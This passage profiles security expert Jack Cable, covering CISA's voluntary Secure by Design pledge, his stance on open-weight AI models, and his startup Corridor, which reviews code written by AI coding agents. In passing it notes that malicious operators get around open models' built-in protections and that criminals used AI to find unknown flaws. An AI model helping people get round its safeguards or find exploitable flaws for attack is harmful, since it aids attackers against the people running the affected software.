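None of the techniques were new. In 2007 MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, listed 13 "unforgivable" types of software defect, and ten of them were still on its 2024 list of the 25 most dangerous, CISA's director wrote (Easterly, in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*). This suggests that knowing the remedies was not enough, and that many companies had too little reason to spend money on them.

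Removing classes of flaw has limits too. A placeholder can stand for a value such as an author's name, but usually not for the name of a table, so programmers still have to build some commands with care. Old code may be expensive to convert. Some flaws come from a missing rule specific to one product. ChangeTip's database would have carried out a negative payment even through a parametrised query, because the command was valid and only the amount was wrong. Safer tools can largely eliminate flaws like two that Cable found, the Air Force's XML flaw and the Chicago one. His ChangeTip find and the Army's file-sharing flaw are harder to prevent this way, so companies would still need people to look for such flaws.

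### The pledge

CISA announced the Secure by Design pledge on 8 May 2024 at the RSA Conference, a large security gathering in San Francisco. The first 68 signatories included Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services. The pledge covers software sold to organisations, and leaves out consumer products and physical devices. CISA listed seven goals for each company to work towards within a year of signing:

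- increase the use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password;
- reduce default passwords, which are the same in every copy of a product;
- significantly reduce at least one class of vulnerability;
- get more customers to install security patches;
- publish a vulnerability disclosure policy that lets the public test its products and promises not to pursue people who follow it in good faith;
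- publish accurate records of its products' vulnerabilities, including their type, and do so promptly for the most serious ones;
- make it easier for customers to find evidence of a break-in.

The pledge does not stop a company from breaking its disclosure policy, a risk Cable had raised in the letter about Voatz.

A company that signs the pledge promises only a "good-faith effort" toward the listed goals and should publicly document any measurable progress. If it makes none, CISA encourages it to explain what it tried. The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA doesn't enforce it or check whether companies keep it.

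Cable was one of three senior advisers on the initiative, with Bob Lord, a former head of security at Yahoo and the Democratic National Committee, and Lauren Zabierek, who had run a cybersecurity project at Harvard. The three appeared together in Lawfare's *Three CISA Senior Advisers on Secure by Design*. According to CyberScoop's *Multiple top CISA officials behind ‘Secure by Design’ resign*, Lord joined CISA in 2022 and soon headed the initiative, and he and Zabierek were two of its chief architects. The phrase "helped lead" in Cable's biographies therefore seems right, but calling him the initiative's founder or head would overstate his role.

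The Record's *With nation-state threats in mind, nearly 70 software firms agree* (2024) reported that Cable spoke at the launch of the pledge. He later explained and defended it in public. He described monthly meetings at which a couple of companies presented their technical work to about 150 people from other signatories, under rules that protected speakers' anonymity.

### Did companies do what they promised?

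A company could sign the pledge for publicity and then do very little. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* pointed out that CISA would have little recourse if signatories picked only the goals they liked, and contrasted the pledge with the European Union's legally binding Cyber Resilience Act. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, raised the lack of any "enforcement mechanism" at a December 2024 hearing, published as the committee's *Design vs. Default* (2025).

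Companies could also measure progress in ways that customers cannot compare. On multi-factor authentication, for example, one company may publish the share of users who have turned it on, while another may write a blog post about changing a setting. Even a count of published vulnerabilities is ambiguous. CISA warns that the count may rise at first when a company looks harder for a class of flaw, so either a rise or a fall can be a sign of progress.

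Cable answered some of these objections in a late October 2024 interview with The Record, *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. He said CISA would not remove companies that did nothing, because leaving them on the list would show customers that they had not followed through. CISA was building a web page that linked to companies' reports, so a missing report would be noticeable. It also wanted a civil-society group to judge progress, so that CISA would not both convene the companies and judge them. CISA could track some goals itself, such as disclosure policies and vulnerability records, but for others, such as default passwords, it depended on what companies published.

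By then 248 companies had signed, and Cable counted "maybe 15 or so" reports showing concrete, measurable progress. That is about 6% of the signatories, although none had yet reached its one-year deadline. He said the results exceeded expectations and cited Microsoft's wider use of multi-factor authentication, Google's work on secure coding and Fortinet's requirement that customers receive automatic security updates.

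These changes are real, but it is hard to know how many the pledge caused. Large companies were already working on security, and some had other reasons to act. For instance, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to Snowflake's plan to block password-only logins, but criminals had already used stolen passwords to steal data from many of Snowflake's customers in 2024.

The same page lists only ten companies. Google is not among them, even though Cable had singled out its progress. This is a problem for Cable's plan to expose the laggards, because customers can't tell whether a missing company did nothing or CISA just didn't link to its report.

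CISA had practical reasons for keeping the pledge voluntary. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix their systems, but Cable told Intel that it mostly lacks such powers over private companies. Making rules compulsory for companies would probably have required Congress to act. Cybersecurity Dive reported that executives also resisted CISA's first version of the pledge, which contained firmer commitments. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chaired the December hearing, said the initiative had worked "because it has been voluntary", and that CISA could lose companies' cooperation if it forced requirements on them.

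Garbarino's argument is better at explaining why so many companies signed than at showing that their products became safer. Jen Easterly, CISA's director, often compared the initiative to the campaign for safer cars that followed Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. But in 1966 Congress passed a law that led to compulsory safety standards for new cars, so the comparison arguably favours the critics. The published evidence can't establish much more than that the pledge probably sped up some work at companies that were already willing. Cable claimed roughly this when he said it helped them make "incremental security improvements" faster.

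### Open AI models

While in government, Cable also published *Preventing Ransomware Attacks at Scale* in *Harvard Business Review* in April 2024, about two weeks before the pledge. That same year, he and Aeva Black, who headed CISA's open source security section, wrote *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, which set out a position on AI models that anyone can download. It was an official post based on CISA's response to a government consultation, so it may not match his personal views in every detail.

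They called these models, whose weights are widely available, "open foundation models" rather than "open source" because people had not agreed on what "open source" meant for AI. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone who has them can run the model on their own computers and modify it.

Cable and Black saw "significant value" in such models for security, competition and innovation, and wanted developers to keep releasing them while reducing the harms. They based this partly on the history of security tools that help both defenders and attackers. They wrote that most security specialists had concluded publishing these tools does more good than harm, because attackers often get them anyway.

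Cable and Black divided the possible harms by the intent of the person or organisation running the model. Someone may want to use a model for cyberattacks or to make sexual images of people without their consent. Cable and Black accepted that such users would get around many of a model's built-in protections, so they suggested measures for each harm. For sexual images, these included supporting victims and filtering training data so that models don't learn to make them. They thought the best defence against AI-assisted hacking was to make ordinary software secure by design.

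Other harms are accidents that the operator wants to avoid, such as one caused by a flaw in a model that a power company uses. Cable and Black thought these deserved equal attention and were easier to address, because the operator has no reason to remove the protections. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open source security, adopted the same distinction and noted that it applies to ordinary software too.

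Cable and Black saw limits to the comparison with open source software. Anyone can read a program's source code to look for a flaw or a backdoor, but a model's weights are a huge collection of numbers that reveal much less. If the developer also withholds the training data, they wrote, users have only a limited ability to find or fix vulnerabilities in the model. They concluded that developers who release weights without data are responsible for making sure the model's outputs are safe. In its 2026 guidance, CISA similarly advised organisations to evaluate "open source" AI differently from other open source software because they may not have the training data, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026).

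The comparison with security tools is the weaker part of their case. Attackers may well get a small hacking program whether or not its author publishes it, but this is less certain for a model that only a few companies can afford to train. Making software secure by design is a sound answer to hacking, but it takes years, and a developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. Secure design also doesn't address harms that don't depend on flawed software.

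Their position was close to the Biden administration's. In its main report on the subject, the administration advised against restricting the wide availability of weights, as CSIS notes in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*. The administration also found it too difficult to conclude whether open models posed more risk than benefit overall. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) were more sceptical in *Open-Access AI*, arguing that open weights would not deliver all the innovation and accountability that their strongest supporters promised.

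### After January 2025

Cable left CISA as the Biden administration ended, after two years in the job. MeriTalk's *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST* dates his departure to January 2025. Lord and Zabierek announced their resignations on 21 April, taking the Trump administration's offer to leave with deferred pay. That left none of the three senior advisers to run the initiative, at a time when CISA was losing staff and money.

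Bridget Bean, the acting director, said CISA still supported the Secure by Design principles but that its approach would "evolve". The software trade group BSA had asked the White House in March to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", without naming Secure by Design. One person who knew the project well told Cybersecurity Dive that CISA might keep it in name while giving it too few resources.

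CISA did not formally close the pledge. In January 2026 its website still invited companies to sign, with the same seven goals. Cable had said in 2024 that CISA planned to add a requirement in the second year that signatories eliminate some of its listed "bad practices", but this had not appeared. Recruitment also seems to have slowed. The number of signatories more than tripled in the first six months, but reports from December 2024 and April 2025 both put it at more than 250.

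The work continued mainly outside the government. Lord and Zabierek joined the Institute for Security and Technology, where Cable is an adjunct adviser, in July 2025. In November 2026 they launched their own software safety organisation to take the work further (DiMolfetta, 2026: *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

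## What is he building, and what does he argue about AI and security?

Cable called Ashwin Ramaswami in November 2024, the day after Ramaswami lost a race for the Georgia State Senate, and suggested starting a company. The two had met at Stanford and had both worked on election security at CISA. Ramaswami had left the agency in 2023, but Cable still worked there. They launched Corridor two months later, according to Forbes' *These 26-Year-Old Founders Quit DHS* (2026), with Cable as chief executive and Ramaswami as chief technology officer.

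In August 2025 the venture firm Conviction led a $5.4 million seed round in Corridor. The company had five employees, and its customers included Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, according to Axios' *Corridor raises $5.4M, hires Alex Stamos as security leader*. Its product at that stage looked for vulnerabilities and sorted incoming bug bounty reports. Alex Stamos, who knew Cable from Stanford and Krebs Stamos Group, invested and joined as chief security officer, and later became chief product officer.

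Corridor (2026) announced in March 2026 that it had raised another $25 million at a $200 million valuation, in a round led by the venture firm Felicis. A valuation is what investors agree a company is worth, and is weak evidence of its sales. Neither the announcement nor Forbes gives Corridor's revenue.

The new investors included people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor. Forbes named Mike Krieger, whom it described as Anthropic's chief product officer, and Christina Cacioppo, who runs the compliance company Vanta. Cable once worked at Vanta, according to his Lawfare biography, which gives no dates. He is also an adjunct senior technical adviser at the Institute for Security and Technology.

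### One change, from request to release

Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding agent to add a page where customers can download their invoices. The agent might write this database command:

`SELECT file FROM invoices WHERE number = ?`

The question mark protects the command against SQL injection. But anyone who enters an invoice number gets that invoice, whoever it belongs to. The Army's file-sharing site had the same kind of flaw when Cable reported it in 2018. A safer command also checks the owner:

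`SELECT file FROM invoices WHERE number = ? AND customer = ?`

The program has to take the customer's identity from the visitor's login, because a visitor who could type it in could pretend to be someone else.

Corridor has three chances to catch the mistake, going by AI Engineer's *Corridor*, a profile drawn from the company's own material:

1. As the agent works, Corridor gives it security guidance. The customer's security team can write a rule in plain English, such as "customers may see only their own invoices", and Corridor adapts it to the code in question.
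2. Before the agent commits the change, which means saving it to the project's history, Corridor scans it for vulnerabilities.
3. Before the change joins the main code, the programmer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge it. Corridor reviews the proposal, and the customer can set a policy that blocks the merge if the flaw is severe enough.

Guidance takes the least work of these because the agent may never write the bad command. But it depends on someone writing down the rule or Corridor inferring it from the rest of the code. The later checks can catch an agent that ignored the rule, but they will be less effective if they don't include the rule either.

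The only figures on how well this works come from Corridor. In written testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026, Cable said that, according to Corridor's internal data, 13% of the code changes coding agents make contain vulnerabilities. He also said that giving an agent specific context at the planning stage cuts vulnerabilities by 60% across Corridor's customers. He did not say how many changes Corridor examined, how it counted vulnerabilities or what it compared the results with. It's also unclear whether the 13% is the rate before or after agents are given that context.

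Andrew Becherer, chief security officer of Sublime, an email security company that uses Corridor, told Forbes that Corridor had caught potentially severe flaws in Sublime's product before release. He said they would have been extremely hard for a human reviewer to find. His account is more specific than most testimonials, but it doesn't include how many flaws Corridor missed or how often it raised false alarms.

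### More code and better attackers

Cable argues publicly that AI multiplies the amount of code that needs checking and makes flaws easier to exploit. He concludes that people cannot keep up by finding and patching flaws one at a time, so security work has to happen while an AI agent is writing the code.

AI writes far more code than it did. *AI and Secure Code Generation* (Aitel and Geer, 2025) reports that AI wrote 25% of new code at Google at the end of 2024. Cable told Congress that the share had reached 75% by April 2026, citing Google's chief executive. He also cited a report from the code-hosting site GitHub of 14 times as much code committed in 2026 as in 2025. He was speaking in June, so this must be a projection or a comparison of rates. Some of that code is presumably experiments that nobody will deploy.

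He told Congress that coding agents write more secure code per line than humans, and that the problem is how much code they write. By his own figures, if the amount of code grows 14-fold and Corridor prevents 60% of the vulnerabilities, there will still be 5.6 times as many as before. This assumes that, without Corridor, agents would introduce vulnerabilities at the same rate per line as humans. A lower rate would reduce that figure, but it would have to be several times lower to keep the total from rising.

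His claim about attackers has independent support, though it was limited at that point. At the same hearing, Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, described a criminal who had used AI to find a flaw unknown to the software's maker and build an attack on it (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). She said this was the only case Google had confirmed, and that Google and the maker fixed the flaw before the planned mass attack. She added that criminals don't need the most powerful models, because they can build software that directs the work of weaker ones.

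Cable argues that defenders' one lasting advantage is that even the strongest models mostly find familiar types of flaw. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, finds buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Programmers have known about these since 1972, and memory-safe languages prevent most of them no matter which model the attacker uses.

In *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?*, a talk to AI engineers, Cable (2026) cited Google's Android as evidence. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's serious reported vulnerabilities in 2019 to 35% in 2022, as Google wrote new code in safer languages, mostly without rewriting old code. Google warns that this correlation doesn't prove the change in languages caused the drop.

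However, Cable said in the same talk that the flaws he sees in customers' AI-written code are increasingly mistakes about who is allowed to do what, like the one in the invoice example. No programming language rules these out. His argument for memory-safe languages is sound, but it does little to support Corridor, because the case for Corridor depends on flaws that can't be recognized without knowledge of a particular business.

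### How often AI writes flawed code

Cable often cites BaxBench, a test from researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of California, Berkeley. It has AI models write the server side of web applications, then checks whether the code works and whether it is secure. In 2025, 62% of the output from top models was either incorrect or vulnerable, and about half of the working code was exploitable, according to CyberScoop's *Vibe coding is here to stay. Can it ever be secure?* That means roughly 24% of the programs did not work, 38% worked but were open to attack, and 38% passed both checks.

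Veracode, a company that sells code security tools, has run larger tests. Its results are not directly comparable with BaxBench's, because BaxBench counts a broken program as a failure.

| Test | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, 2025 | Top models | 62% incorrect or vulnerable |
| BaxBench, as Cable cited it in June 2026 | Best coding models | About a third incorrect or vulnerable |
| Veracode, mid-2025 | More than 100 | Nearly half of tasks vulnerable |
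| Veracode, as Forbes cited it in March 2026 | GPT-5 | A quarter of tasks vulnerable |

Cable has not always been careful with these numbers. His written testimony correctly said that this third of the code had "security or correctness issues". In his spoken statement that day, he said the best models introduce vulnerabilities roughly a third of the time, which wrongly counts broken programs as insecure. Hendrix (2026) published the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

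None of these tests shows that AI is worse than people. Veracode's chief technology officer said in 2024 that 41% of AI-generated code contained vulnerabilities, about the same as most human code. The tests also use fairly small, self-contained tasks. An agent working on a large existing product could do better, because it can copy the product's safe code, or worse, because it has more rules to follow.

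BaxBench is also awkward for Corridor, which says its guidance prevents 60% of vulnerabilities. BaxBench gave models security instructions from "an unrealistic oracle that anticipates all security pitfalls", and CyberScoop reported that this helped only a little. Corridor's guidance presumably can't anticipate every pitfall. The difference may be that newer models are better at following instructions, as Cable says they are. He cited academic work from 2026 in which carefully chosen security context improved agents' code, but his testimony did not say by how much.

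A hackathon in Poland in April 2025 suggests why Cable wants protection to be automatic. SplxAI, a security company that sponsored the event, judged that 80% of the 40 teams building software with AI agents added no security beyond what the models already had. Some turned down an extra checking agent because it made their product less accurate and blocked too many actions. The teams had little reason to care about security at a hackathon, but a company in a hurry might also reject Corridor if it raised too many false alarms.

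### AI that finds and fixes flaws

AI can also repair software, which complicates Cable's claim that "we will not be able to patch our way out". He points out that by 22 May 2026, software makers had fixed only 6% of the more than 1,500 vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported using Mythos. That is a serious backlog, but the count is early, and some makers had probably had little time to respond.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did much better. It released fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. An earlier Anthropic model had found 22. The 271 fixes are more than 6% of 1,500, or about 90, so the two counts must cover different sets of flaws. Curl, a widely used open source component, reported only one new vulnerability from Mythos. Cable gave Congress both examples and said the evidence was mixed on whether each new model will keep finding many more flaws.

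Firefox's experience suggests that an organisation with enough skilled staff can patch a large batch of vulnerabilities. A project with one or two volunteers may not manage it unless AI also helps with the fixes. Google's CodeMender is one attempt to provide that help. Joyce said it can write, check and apply patches automatically, but she gave no success rate in her testimony.

Cable is also optimistic about using AI to fix code. He said that security rewrites that once took years and millions of dollars now take weeks and thousands of dollars, though he gave no example. If he is right, it will become much cheaper to fix both old code and new code that agents have written. Preventing flaws would still have an advantage, because a fix helps customers only once they install it.

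### Would better models make Corridor unnecessary?

The obvious threat to Corridor is that coding agents will stop making these mistakes, or that the companies that make them will build in the same checks. The table shows a trend in that direction. Aitel and Geer wrote in 2025 that models were improving rapidly "in every dimension we can measure".

Cable's best answer is that even an intelligent model can lack the information it needs. It may know everything about databases, but it hasn't trained on a company's private rules, so it can't know which employees should see which records. He gave the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which reportedly introduced a flaw into a smart contract (a program that controls cryptocurrency), allowing someone to steal a couple of million dollars.

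This is a good reason to give agents more context, but it doesn't show that customers need a separate company to do it. They could write their rules in a document and tell the agent to read it, and the agent's maker could add scans and reviews. Cable told CyberScoop in 2025 that coding tools "ought to prioritize" guardrails and assume that users can't catch bugs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that AI developers should share responsibility for secure code with users and others. If the companies that make coding tools follow this advice, they will take over some of Corridor's work.

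Corridor may still be useful to a customer whose programmers use several agents, since it can apply one set of rules to all of them. A separate reviewer might also notice things the agent missed, although that is less likely if both rely on the same model. This will matter more if Cable was right to predict, in mid-2026, that within six to 12 months AI rather than people would review most of the code companies release.

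Corridor depends on the companies that could replace it. Cursor has been its customer and product partner, and people at Cursor have invested in it. Their backing suggests that some insiders expect there to be room for a separate product, but startup investors expect many of their investments to fail.

### What he wants from government

Cable's first recommendation to Congress in 2026 was to let federal agencies and contractors use AI to write code, but require guardrails that prevent whole classes of vulnerability. Corridor sells such guardrails, so this rule would probably bring it business. The recommendation may still be right, and it follows from what he argued at CISA. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict of interest by requiring secure results rather than a type of tool.

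He had suggested something closer to this at a hearing a year earlier, in May 2025, when he said that government purchasing rules pay too much attention to a vendor's internal security and too little to the security of its products. He has also encouraged private customers to press their vendors for safer software (Beard, 2025, *Former CISA officials call for market incentives as next step*).

At the 2025 hearing, the committee's chairman, Mark Green, asked why software makers do not pay for faulty products as makers of medical devices do. Cable said the situation was unfair and that "we need to consider a software liability regime" for preventable vulnerabilities, according to the US House of Representatives record. He wanted it to include a safe harbour, which would protect companies that meet a set standard from claims. Such a regime would go well beyond CISA's voluntary pledge. He did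 not say what the standard should be, or whether the maker of a coding agent should be liable for flaws in the code it writes.

His recent proposals also cover two of his older interests, security research and open source software. In *Advancing Secure by Design Through Security Research* (Easterly and Cable, 2025), he and CISA's former director urged policymakers to protect security research. He told Congress that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act should exempt good-faith researchers so they don't have to rely on prosecutors' discretion. In 2026 he asked lawmakers to pass the Securing Open Source Software Act and to fund a multi-billion-dollar non-profit to rewrite and maintain critical open source components.

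Cable favours wide access to AI models. He called it "generally futile" to try to restrict what models can do, because developers of open-weight models can train them on the output of closed ones. He wants the government to support American open-weight models, since he believes companies use Chinese ones mainly because they perform best. The Trump administration has taken a similar position. In August 2026 the national cyber director said the administration wanted American open-source AI to become a leading choice worldwide, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

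Cable also welcomed the White House's decision in June 2026 to make government vetting of the most capable models voluntary. Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman, asked him what would stop a developer from selling a dangerous model to the highest bidder before defenders could prepare. Cable replied that open-weight models were only a couple of months behind, so attackers already had similar capabilities.

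Magaziner was not persuaded, and his argument was the better one here. Large financial institutions had told him that Mythos found thousands of vulnerabilities they hadn't known about. A lag of even two months would give them time to fix some of these before attackers caught up, and the vetting period under discussion was only 30 days. Cable's point is stronger against long restrictions, which would keep a model from defenders after attackers had an equivalent.

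Later that month, he joined a letter led by Stamos that urged the White House to lift export controls on Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. He argued that the benefit to defenders far outweighed the risk. This is consistent with what he wrote about open models at CISA, before he had a company to promote. But his investors include people at Anthropic, which stood to gain if the government agreed.
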